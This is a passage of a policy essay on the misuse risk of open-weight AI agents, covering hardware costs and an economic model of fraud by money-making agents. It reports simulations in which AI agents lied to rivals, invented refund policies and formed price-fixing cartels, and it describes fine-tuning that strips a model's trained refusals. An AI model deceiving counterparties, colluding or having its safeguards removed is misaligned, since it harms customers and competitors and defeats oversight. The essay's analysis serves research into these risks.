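# Open-weight AI agents and mass misuse: the risk of downloadable agents and the policy debate over releasing them

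## Open-weight agents and what changes when a model can be downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Several companies now publish models that can work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The policy question is whether publishing a capable agent lets many people do serious harm they could not otherwise do, and how to weigh that harm against the benefits of openness. Developers have to answer this question before each release, because nobody can take a published model back.

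A language model consists of a very large file of weights and a much smaller program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Nearly all of the model's abilities are in the weights, so anyone who has the file has those abilities. The model only produces text on its own, but it becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it described Ergo sorting a weekend's worth of customer support email from a single prompt, with no further human input. For a task like this, the program gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model generates a request to open the inbox, and the program opens it and returns the messages. The model then generates a label or a draft reply, and the loop continues until the model generates a note that the job is done.

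The operator is the person or organisation that starts the loop and sets its goal, here perhaps the owner of an online shop. The same parts that handle customer support could send false invoices if given a different instruction and mailbox. The obstacles to this are the operator's conscience, the law, and any safeguards the developer trained into the model or a host put around it.

People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. The distinction matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but it matters little for misuse because the weights alone are enough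 to run and alter one.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and put it about three months behind the best closed models. Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also lists GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. Amazon compared Ergo with models from outside China, including Mistral Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

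### The same request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose an operator tells an agent to write to a list of pensioners, posing as their bank. If the model is hosted, that instruction and every later step of the agent's loop go to servers that the developer or a licensee runs. The host can check who the customer is, keep records and search them for signs of abuse. If the operator has downloaded the model, the text can stay on a machine the operator controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count this loss of central monitoring among the basic difficulties of open weights in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Researchers also cannot easily trace how people use these models, so any estimate of misuse depends on the cases that happen to come to light.

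Harmful requests are also harder to block once a model can be downloaded. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and hosts add filters, which are separate programs that block harmful input or output. A downloaded model has no filter unless the operator chooses to run one. It keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them, and Casper and colleagues write that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to do this.

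Most operators would not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. How dangerous that model is depends on what it can do, which OpenAI tried to measure for its own open-weight gpt-oss models. Users can also get past a hosted model's refusals by rephrasing their requests, and Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can override its guardrails, but the host has a chance to notice.

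A host that notices misuse can close the account. The fraudster may open another under a false name or move to a competitor, so a ban probably slows people down more often than it stops them. Getting around it still takes time and can leave a trail. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to close. Some developers, including Meta, publish weights under restrictive licences, but a licence only gives the developer a legal claim against violators, whom it would first have to find.

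Faults also come to light after release, when a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not the copies people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the hosted model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of gpt-oss, but it could not make anyone install it, and an operator who profits from the fault has a reason not to.

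Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether they can be withdrawn. A host can switch a model off for every user. A developer who regrets releasing a model's weights can ask download sites to delete the files, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider a real barrier to many casual misusers. Deletion doesn't stop a determined misuser, because copies survive on private disks and other sites. A company that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot reverse a release.

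A developer therefore has to take most of its measures against misuse before it releases the weights. Releasing a model in stages can give it more time to do so. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, report that the company first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened hosted access, and published the weights only once its safety evaluations were complete. Moonshot AI also began with a hosted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and published the weights on 4 November. During those twelve days, it could have monitored how people used the model and withdrawn it. However, the launch announcement on its Kimi website had already promised the weights by 4 November, and a date fixed in advance leaves little room to act on problems found during the hosted period.

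### What it takes to run a large model

"Anyone can download it" is true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and "anyone can run it" is not. The obstacle is memory. A computer has to hold all the weights at once to run the model at a useful speed, and the cloud company DigitalOcean gives the arithmetic for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 4\ \text{bits} \div 8\ \text{bits per byte} = 1.4 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

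That is 1.4 terabytes, more than forty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. The chip maker AMD puts the actual file at about 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs working memory on top of that. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives the easiest set-up as eight of Nvidia's or AMD's large data-centre processors in one machine. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user ran it on sixteen older Nvidia processors across two servers.

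K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Only about 104 billion are active at any one step, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This saves computation but not memory, because the next step may use different parameters.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Mozilla compared the best open models that fit on different kinds of hardware, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. The best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored twenty-three points below. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the leading models scored between 53 and 58 in late October. A model that runs on one processor is therefore a good deal weaker, but it may still be capable enough for some frauds, since writing a convincing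 fake letter from a bank takes far less ability than breaking into the bank's systems.

An operator can run an open-weight model without owning the hardware or using the developer's own service. One way is to rent a server by the hour and load any weights onto it, including altered ones. The cloud company knows who is paying and can end the rental, but it does not ordinarily monitor what its customers' programs are doing. The other way is to send requests to a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

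A third-party host can log requests, filter them and ban customers, just as a developer can. Much of the everyday use of open-weight models therefore passes through servers where someone could monitor it. But the host doesn't have exclusive control of the weights, so a customer it bans can run the same agent through a laxer host or on a rented server.

Tse and colleagues conclude that for the very largest models the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, who can afford the computing power and expertise. This seems right for altering such a model. I am less sure it holds for using one, because an altered copy only has to be made once and the rental market spreads the cost of running it.

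### Benefits, and how to count the added risk

Supporters of open weights usually argue first that open models cost less. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points at 60% of the price. Among hosted services, the price advantage varies. By Willison's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Self-hosting brings infrastructure and computing costs, which the developers Mozilla surveyed named more often than any other difficulty with open models.

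Privacy is a stronger argument. A hospital or a law firm that runs the model on its own machines sends no patient notes or client files to anybody. The same goes for places with a poor connection, and Mozilla's example is of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal at all. (That model fits on a phone. It is a good case for open models in general, and says little about whether to publish an agent of 2.8 trillion parameters.)

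Independence matters to governments as much as to firms. Whoever holds the weights does not depend on a few companies, most of them American, to keep a service running, keep its price down or support a language with few speakers. Researchers also benefit, because some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. Tse and colleagues argue that security teams can defend against hackers by adapting a model and running it on their own systems, both to look for weaknesses and to respond to attacks.

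Some of these benefits don't require a public release. Developers can give access only to vetted researchers and security teams, which Tse and colleagues think would preserve much of the outside scrutiny. Privacy and independence are harder to separate from the risk, because a model whose use no outsider can see or switch off is useful to a fraudster for the same reasons it is useful to a hospital.

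Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a new open-weight model only matches one that anyone can already download, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if both models are dangerous.

Comparing a new release with what is already available is sensible, but a lot depends on the baseline. Tse and colleagues would compare it with hosted models as well as existing tools, and they observe that most current evaluations don't compare it with any system. A hosted model that can be used to do the same harm is a fair baseline only to the extent that its host fails to prevent that use.

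The other difficulty, Bengio and colleagues warn, is that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each is acceptable compared with the last. If ten releases each added 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total would be 63% higher, though no single developer would have done anything that looked reckless. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to compare each new model with its predecessor and to review periodically whether the general rise in capability has shifted the threshold for release.

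## An agent told to make money and avoid legal trouble: the argument and the reply from competition

How much risk a release adds depends on what people would do with the model. Much of the worry about agents concerns people who have no particular wish to hurt anyone and would simply like some extra income. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the fear briefly. Its argument comes to this:

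1. An open-weight agent will soon be good enough to pay for its own computing and make a modest profit when someone gives it full internet access and tells it to make as much money as possible.
2. If that profit beats what the same money would earn in the market, with a margin for the extra risk, people will start huge numbers of these agents.
3. Agents without legal or ethical limits may earn more, so much of this activity will consist of scams and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).
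4. Nobody can undo it, because the agents can back themselves up wherever there is a computer to run them.

The author concludes that the result would be a flood of agents, with effects anywhere from disruptive to "semi-apocalyptic". The author gives about a 35% chance that something vaguely like this happens in the next few years, but does not show how they reached that figure.

Whether an agent can pay its own way is a matter of fact. The post's author guesses that it would have to be slightly better than the best closed models of the day, which still lacked reliability over long tasks and the ability to set good goals. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed ones, so an ability of this kind would probably not stay behind a host for long. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the break-even condition as an inequality:

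$$\text{expected revenue} \geq \text{model} + \text{tools} + \text{servers} + \text{fees} + \text{retries}$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over a day or a week. The right side is the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could meet this condition for long in realistic settings, partly because small early errors build up over a long task. They also note that tests rarely measure revenue and cost together, so an agent that completes a job in a test may still lose money on it.

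Other writers have imagined similar futures. *The capitalist agent*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI-run businesses whose only measure of success is the money they earn. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues (2023) is a short story in which hobbyists release an agent that improves and copies itself until it has spread across the internet. The agent's goal is a higher score on a set of tests, not money. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the story that the best systems would always be in the big labs and that the open models of 2023 weren't smart enough. The big labs still have the best systems, though their lead is narrow, and his comment about the 2023 models is little guide to those of 2026.

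Such stories often conflate two dangers that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes: people deliberately launching agents that spread, and agents spreading on their own initiative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing work by the evaluator METR, treats making money as one component of autonomous replication, along with acquiring computers, installing copies and adapting to countermeasures. An operator who wants an income needs an agent that can do much less than that, because a person can start the agent, pay the first bill and collect the earnings. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a digital wallet with whoever launched them, or to pay that person a cut, because those arrangements give people a reason to launch them.

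### What "keep me out of legal trouble" can mean

The agent in the LessWrong post is told only to make money. A cautious operator would add something like "and keep me out of legal trouble", and how much harm the agent does depends heavily on how it acts on that instruction.

The agent may simply obey the law and earn what it can from translation, small software jobs or reselling. People may find the results tiresome, for example if an online bookshop fills up with hastily generated cookbooks, but nobody has to buy them.

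Or the agent may do anything the law doesn't forbid. For example, it could book every free slot at a driving-test centre and resell them where that is legal, or offer a subscription that is almost impossible to cancel, but only in countries that don't regulate cancellation. People have always looked for gaps in the law, but finding them takes many hours of dull reading, which an agent can do cheaply.

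The instruction could also mean that the operator must not get caught. Fraud then becomes acceptable as long as the expected penalty stays low. If the operator faces a 1% monthly risk of a punishment that would cost $50,000, the expected penalty is $500 a month. The agent can reduce this by stealing less, which helps the victims, or by hiding the fraud better. If concealment cuts the monthly risk to 0.1%, the expected penalty falls to $50 a month, but the victims lose as much as before.

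An operator doesn't have to choose between these meanings and may prefer not to. An operator who gives one vague instruction and then checks only the account balance may never learn how the agent made the money. A model that still has its trained refusals will probably favor lawful work, at least when the alternative is obviously criminal. An altered copy may not, and the operator may have downloaded it for that reason.

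### The reply from competition

The argument is weakest where it moves from one profitable agent to huge numbers of them. The profits of the first few operators will disappear once a million people are running the same agent. One commenter under the post made the objection in terms of wages, writing that "labor's value is relative, not absolute". The commenter argued that even if the open-weight model were the best on the market, an independent copy would have to compete with copies owned by companies, which get computing, storage and electricity more cheaply and already have customers. Any firm that wanted another worker could start one for less than the independent agent needs to keep running.

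Suppose an operator uses an agent to translate product manuals, charging $20 a manual and spending $5 on computing. Others download the same model, and the price falls to $6. Then a company with its own data centre, which spends $3 a manual, starts charging $4. At that price the first operator loses $1 on every manual, even though neither the operator nor the model has got worse.

The commenter thought crime would offer no escape from competition, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would corner that market with the same advantages on a smaller scale. Phishing, in which a fraudster imitates a bank or shop to collect people's passwords, provides some historical support for the idea that crowded crimes pay badly. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued that phishing pays badly because it is easy. One phisher had bought the necessary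 software for $60. They argued that newcomers keep arriving until the average phisher earns no more than in other work open to them. They estimated American losses at about $61 million a year. Another study had counted 113,000 participants in an underground market for stolen data, and if they shared that sum equally, each would get about $540.

Herley and Florêncio admit that this estimate is rough. They multiplied the number of victims by the median loss in a survey, $200, because they suspected that a few exaggerated claims had pushed the mean up to $886. If a few victims really did lose far more than the rest, using the median leaves out most of the money. But using the mean only raises the income to about $2,400 a year per phisher, so phishing looks like a poor job either way.

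Criminal uses of AI show early signs of the same crowding. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and concluded that market saturation was helping to stop new AI-related harms from growing.

Competition takes time to erode profits, so people who get in early can do well. Herley and Florêncio cite the English privateers who plundered Spanish and French ships in the 1620s. Danger and poor information kept rivals away at first, and newcomers took up to four years to drive out the excess profits. An agent that anyone can download should attract imitators much faster. But published weights don't include the prompts, accounts and tricks that make an agent profitable, which could slow imitators down. Anyone who finds a working method has good reason to keep it secret, and *The capitalist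 agent* predicts that the people who build the first AI-run businesses will keep theirs secret.

Another commenter under the LessWrong post made what seems to be the most important rejoinder, that lawful businesses will not use up the criminal opportunities. A translation firm with cheap computing takes customers from a lone operator's translation agent, but it does not compete with an agent that impersonates those customers' bank. Only other criminals do, and if a cartel can run the fraud more cheaply than a lone operator, the operator earns nothing but the victims still lose their savings.

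Competition might even push some operators toward crime. Someone whose lawful agent barely covers its costs can shut it down or let it try a less crowded line of work, which may be illegal. Most people whose side business fails do not turn to fraud, and there is no good evidence on how many would if an agent did the work and they could avoid asking how it made the money. But if there are very many operators, even a small fraction of them could be a lot of people.

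### The price of running an agent out of sight

The claim that companies can undercut a lone operator depends on the cost of computing, and prices are available for Kimi K3. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) compares the cost of using the model through a hosted service with the cost of renting a server to run it privately. The prices come from DigitalOcean, which sells both. K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so it should cost about the same to run privately.

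A suitable server with eight AMD processors costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, even when idle. A heavy user of the hosted service, using 50 million tokens a month, pays at most $750. An operator with one busy agent would therefore pay nearly forty times as much to run it where no model host can monitor it.

The difference shrinks as the operator adds agents, since one server can handle many requests at once. Dugan calculates that renting starts to save money at around forty heavy users, and notes that these could all be agents working for one person. The server's memory can hold about 300 simultaneous requests of up to 128,000 tokens each. With 300 agents, each would cost about $93 a month, if the processors could keep up.

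Large companies do better still. Northflank (2026), another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for serving K3. At DigitalOcean's price, 64 processors would cost more than $220,000 a month, which makes sense only for a business with many customers.

These prices support the competition reply and also bear directly on misuse. Someone with one or two agents will normally use a host that can monitor them, or run a smaller, weaker model at home. To run the largest models unobserved, an operator needs dozens of agents busy around the clock and $27,800 a month to spend before any of them has earned anything. An organised criminal group seems more likely to manage this than a teenager acting alone.

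But a gang could load an altered copy of the model onto one rented server and sell access to forty fraudsters, who would each need to pay only $695 to cover the rent. Criminals have worked this way for years. Hughes and colleagues describe how makers of hacking tools found it more profitable to sell a running service than the tools themselves, because their customers needed so much help using them. A fraudster who bought such a service would pay the low price of a hosted model, and the host would have no interest in stopping fraud.

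Running costs are also likely to fall. Qu and colleagues mention a smaller open-weight model, MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or about $730 a month for an agent running continuously. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* adds that smaller open-weight models are improving quickly, so a given task needs less and less hardware.

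### A model of free entry

A little arithmetic shows what competition does to the victims as well as to the operators. The numbers here are only illustrative, though the starting cost of $500 a month per agent is not far below the prices above. Let N agents run similar frauds, and let their total monthly takings be

$$T(N) = \$50{,}000 \times \sqrt{N}$$

The square root means that each new agent adds less than the one before, because the agents pester the same people and spoil each other's tricks. Doubling their number raises the total by only about 41%. Each agent costs its operator c a month in computing, plus an expected penalty e. Anyone can join in, so new agents keep arriving as long as the average agent takes more than it costs. Entry stops when

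$$\frac{T(N)}{N} = c + e, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad N = \left(\frac{50{,}000}{c+e}\right)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad T = \frac{50{,}000^2}{c+e}$$

The first agent makes $50,000 from $500 of computing. A return that high attracts more people to run agents, and it disappears as they compete.

| Computing cost per agent (c) | Expected penalty (e) | Agents when entry stops | Total taken per month | Operators' profit |
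|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | 10,000 | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 | $0 | 1,000,000 | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 | $500 | 2,500 | $2.5 million | $0 |

The operators make no profit in any of the three cases (in the last one, half the takings only compensate them for the risk of punishment). But when computing becomes ten times cheaper, the victims lose ten times as much. Competition limits what the operators keep, and the victims' money goes to pay for computing instead.

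Competition can even increase victims' losses. If a single gang could keep everyone else from running agents, and it paid $500 per agent for computing and expected no penalty, it would earn the most by running 2,500 agents. They would take $2.5 million from victims and leave the gang a profit of $1.25 million. Under free entry, victims would lose twice as much, and no operator would make a large profit.

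The same calculation is less worrying when the trade is lawful. If the agents sell translations, T is what customers willingly pay, and cheaper computing means that more people get manuals they can read. An operator won't earn enough to live on, but the agents do no harm beyond annoying some people with advertising. The reply from competition therefore works well against the fear of a flood of lawful money-making agents, but it shows only that fraudsters will earn little, not that mass fraud won't happen.

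### Whether the victims run out

The square root is an assumption, and a different curve can reverse the result. Herley and Florêncio borrowed theirs from the economics of fishing. They imagine a pool of money, X, that phishers are able to steal. Left alone, the pool grows at a rate f(X), as people open accounts and put money into them. Phishers take H out of it per unit of time, so that

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = f(X) - m\,H$$

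The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who has lost one dollar becomes more careful with the rest. In the long run, phishers can take only as much as the pool replaces. More effort brings in more money until it starts to drain the pool, and then the total take falls, as in an overfished sea. Past that point, cheaper tools attract more phishers but reduce the total amount they steal.

The effect can be large. Suppose each agent takes $1,000 × (1 − N/20,000) a month, where N is the number of agents. If computing costs $500 per agent each month, entry stops at 10,000 agents, which together take $5 million a month, as before. If it costs $50, entry stops at 19,000 agents, which together take $950,000 a month.

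Which curve is nearer the truth depends on whether agents run out of victims. Phishers in 2008 mostly chased the same bank customers with the same trick. A capable agent can change the trick or move on to other victims, and lower costs make more victims worth attacking. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) gives an example from extortion. Gangs had come to prefer large organisations, with average payouts above $2 million, because each attack needed skilled people. A complete run of the paper's AI-driven prototype used about 70 cents' worth of computing. At that price, an attack that works once in a thousand tries breaks even on a $700 ransom, leaving aside the cost of collecting it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) assumes attackers of this sort, who want the largest total profit from many varied victims and so can tolerate frequent failures.

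The comparison to an overfished sea therefore seems to fit a single worn-out scam, but it is doubtful for agents that can switch between scams. There is also reason to expect more activity than human phishers produced. They mainly spent their own time, so it made sense to stop once other work paid better. An operator who spends ten minutes a day on an agent gives up very little other work, so the activity can continue until its returns fall to roughly the price of computing.

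The sum stolen is also a poor measure of the harm. Herley and Florêncio thought the loss of trust in email and online shopping mattered more than the stolen dollars, and in a later newspaper article Florêncio and Herley (2012) wrote that cleaning up after an attack costs people far more than the attacker gains. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million in gross revenue worldwide. The true ratio is probably higher than the 100 to 1 these figures give, because the cost estimate covers only the United States.

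Spam is an extreme case because it mainly wastes the time of people who never buy anything. An earlier version of the study put the ratio for spam at three times that for car theft. The difference between gain and harm still matters for the overfishing example, where cheaper computing cut the takings by about four fifths but nearly doubled the number of agents. If the harm depends more on how many attempts people have to fend off than on how many succeed, people could be worse off even though the fraudsters steal less.

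### What the model leaves out

Both curves hold the victims' defences fixed, but in practice AI makes defence cheaper too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists tasks that language models can do for software maintainers, such as reading unfamiliar code, reproducing faults and drafting fixes. Better defences would lower the $50,000 in the formula, and the total stolen would fall by a larger proportion. Halving that figure to $25,000, with computing at $500 and no expected penalty, cuts the total from $5 million to $1.25 million, because each agent steals less and fewer agents are worth running.

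Running a million agents on a model of K3's size would also require more than 3,300 servers, with about 27,000 processors in total, at 300 agents per server. Criminals would have to outbid everyone else who wants that hardware, so the cost per agent would rise and entry would stop sooner. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), a newsletter essay, treats computing power as the main limit once open-weight models can support such agents. Using smaller models or hijacked computers would loosen that limit.

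Stolen money is hard to turn into spendable money. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out, along with routine administration and dealing with customers, among the main obstacles to expanding a criminal business. Cheaper computing does little to make cashing out easier if banks and exchanges are watching for suspicious transfers. If cashing out costs $450 a month per agent and there is no expected penalty, a fall in the price of computing from $500 to $50 raises the total stolen from about $2.6 million to $5 million. This increase is serious but far smaller than the tenfold rise in the table. Of all the omissions, this one probably best explains why a cheap and capable agent would not immediately produce a crime wave.

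The last omission makes things worse. Free entry stops at zero profit only if operators care about profit, and the LessWrong post points out that some will not. A government or a terrorist group could aim agents at an enemy and use the money they take to cover part of their costs. If operators like these are willing to lose $300 a month on each $500 agent, entry continues until 62,500 agents are taking $12.5 million a month.

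People who are merely too hopeful can have the same effect. Herley and Florêncio suspected that many phishers kept going at a loss because they had read stories of easy money and expected their luck to change. They also suggested that experienced phishers earned more by selling tools and services to these newcomers than by phishing. A seller of ready-made money-making agents could likewise profit even if hardly any customers did.

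## Experiments in which agents were told to make money

Researchers have tested, mostly in simulations, what an agent does when told to make money and left alone. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the best-known simulation, a vending-machine business, mainly to test whether an agent could keep such a business going at all. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived. After about 18 simulated days it announced that it was closing the business, then sent emails protesting the fees it still had to pay.

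By 2026 agents could run the business, and researchers began to study how they ran it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, the AI safety company that maintains the simulation, to test 20 commercially available models. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. For a simulated year it had to find and negotiate with suppliers, set prices and answer complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct.

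Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation in the product, and others invented company policies against returns. The simulation charged them $2 a day plus a fee for every token they generated, so longer reasoning cost them more. Agents that at first weighed each refund request later dismissed most of them, often without reading them. In some experiments, four agents shared a market and could email one another. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. They fell out when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

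Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate because the agents linked it to profit in their reasoning logs. The examples don't show how common such behaviour is.

### How often the agents lied

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 year-long runs of Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench. The runs used 13 closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably but none about honesty. A language model sorted the emails, and a separate program checked factual claims against the simulator's records.

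Of these emails, 325 (12.6%) contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. Every run included at least one such email. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest. The ranking is imprecise because one model sent only 21 emails.

About 65% of the offending emails were false statements of fact, typically about a payment or delivery that had not happened. An agent that falsely writes "I've paid you" may have lost track rather than lied. Li and colleagues could audit 131 of the false claims using summaries of the agents' reasoning, and they found no deceptive intent in any of them. Excluding those 131 lowers the rate to 7.5%. But the agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their own bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had read its record within the previous simulated day. A rival who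 ships goods because of such an email is harmed equally whether the sender lied or was careless.

The true rate may also be higher than 12.6%, because the sorting model caught only 57% of the bad emails among 50 that one of the researchers labelled by hand.

An agent's conduct also depended on who it was dealing with. The odds of a bad email were 65% higher if the recipient had recently sent a bad one. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which put six agents in charge of coffee farms, roasters and shops for 90 simulated days, likewise found that misconduct depended on the other party as well as on the agent proposing it. If this carries over to real markets, a few dishonest agents could make the others behave worse.

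Li and colleagues counted only emails between agents, so none of these figures covers refunds. How often agents cheat their customers matters more for mass misuse, but it is still unknown.

### What competition did to profits and cartels

Twelve of the models had also run the business alone. Their average profit for the year was 53% lower with competitors, at $1,447 compared with $3,076 alone. The free-entry model's square-root rule predicts a similar fall, of half, for four agents, though one comparison isn't enough to confirm the rule. An agent making $1,447 a year earns its owner about $120 a month.

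Price-fixing is an obvious way to escape this. In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a round with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch), giving up one cent a bottle to win every customer who compared prices.

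This is roughly what sceptics of easy profits would expect. If three sellers couldn't hold a price floor, thousands who had all downloaded the same model would be unlikely to hold one.

The LessWrong argument also assumed that agents without scruples may earn more, and Andon Labs' posts give this some support. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, though it still sometimes joined price cartels. The next model Andon Labs reviewed, Claude Fable 5, behaved worse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote from a rival and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 then set the record for the solo test while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

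Three successive models from one company are weak evidence because they differ in many ways besides honesty. Across the twelve models that Li and colleagues could compare, solo profit had almost no correlation with the rate of bad emails (−0.07). A better test, which open weights make easy, would be to run one model with and without its trained refusals and compare the balances.

### How open-weight models performed

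The first five rows of the table below show average closing balances when a model ran the business alone on Vending-Bench 2. This harder version of the test added problems such as dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Opus 5 solo figure and the three competitive results come from the Japanese news site TechFeed, and the other solo figures come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

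| Model | Weights | Setting | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | alone | $11,182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | alone | $7,204 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | alone | $6,144 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | alone | $5,634 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | alone | $5,478 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | competing, July 2026 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | competing, July 2026 | about $7,000 |
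| Kimi K3 | open | competing, July 2026 | about $3,200 |

GLM-5.1 finished slightly ahead of one of Google's main models, so a downloadable model can run this business about as well as some closed ones. Kimi K3 earned less than half as much as either of its two rivals. One round is very little evidence, but if that result is typical, the owner of an open-weight agent would be competing against rivals with better agents and cheaper computing.

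Open-weight models don't seem more honest. In simulated auctions described in the LessWrong post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, DeepSeek R1 repeatedly proposed minimum prices to the other sellers. DeepSeek v3.2 was among the 20 models in the Harvard study.

Agents may have earned high balances in these simulations partly because the environment was easy. *AutoVend* (2026) gave a single agent 20 vending machines in factories, offices and housing blocks, all supplied from one warehouse, and charged it for each restocking trip. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules.

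### What owners ask for

Nobody asked the agents in the vending studies to be dishonest. Real operators might ask, or might deliberately avoid asking. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who could hand a task to a machine and profit from cheating on it. Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, people cheated more when a machine acted for them, especially when they only had to set a general goal without spelling out the dishonest part (summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*).

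"Make as much money as you can" is a goal of that kind. Cheating in a laboratory task is much less serious than defrauding a pensioner, so these results can't be used to estimate how many owners would tolerate fraud. But they weaken the assumption that people who would never commit fraud themselves would stop an agent from committing it.

The machines were also much more likely than human helpers to comply fully when people openly asked them to cheat. Köbis and colleagues could reduce this compliance with explicit prohibitions written for the task, but usually couldn't eliminate it.

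### Stealing from blockchain contracts

Vending agents drift into misconduct while running a lawful business. Another group of researchers told agents to steal, using a private copy of a blockchain so that the theft could hurt nobody. The agents attacked smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money automatically. The code of these contracts is often public, and a flaw in it can let a stranger withdraw other people's funds. Smart contracts are unusually convenient for measuring what an attack is worth, because the digital money taken in the simulation has a price.

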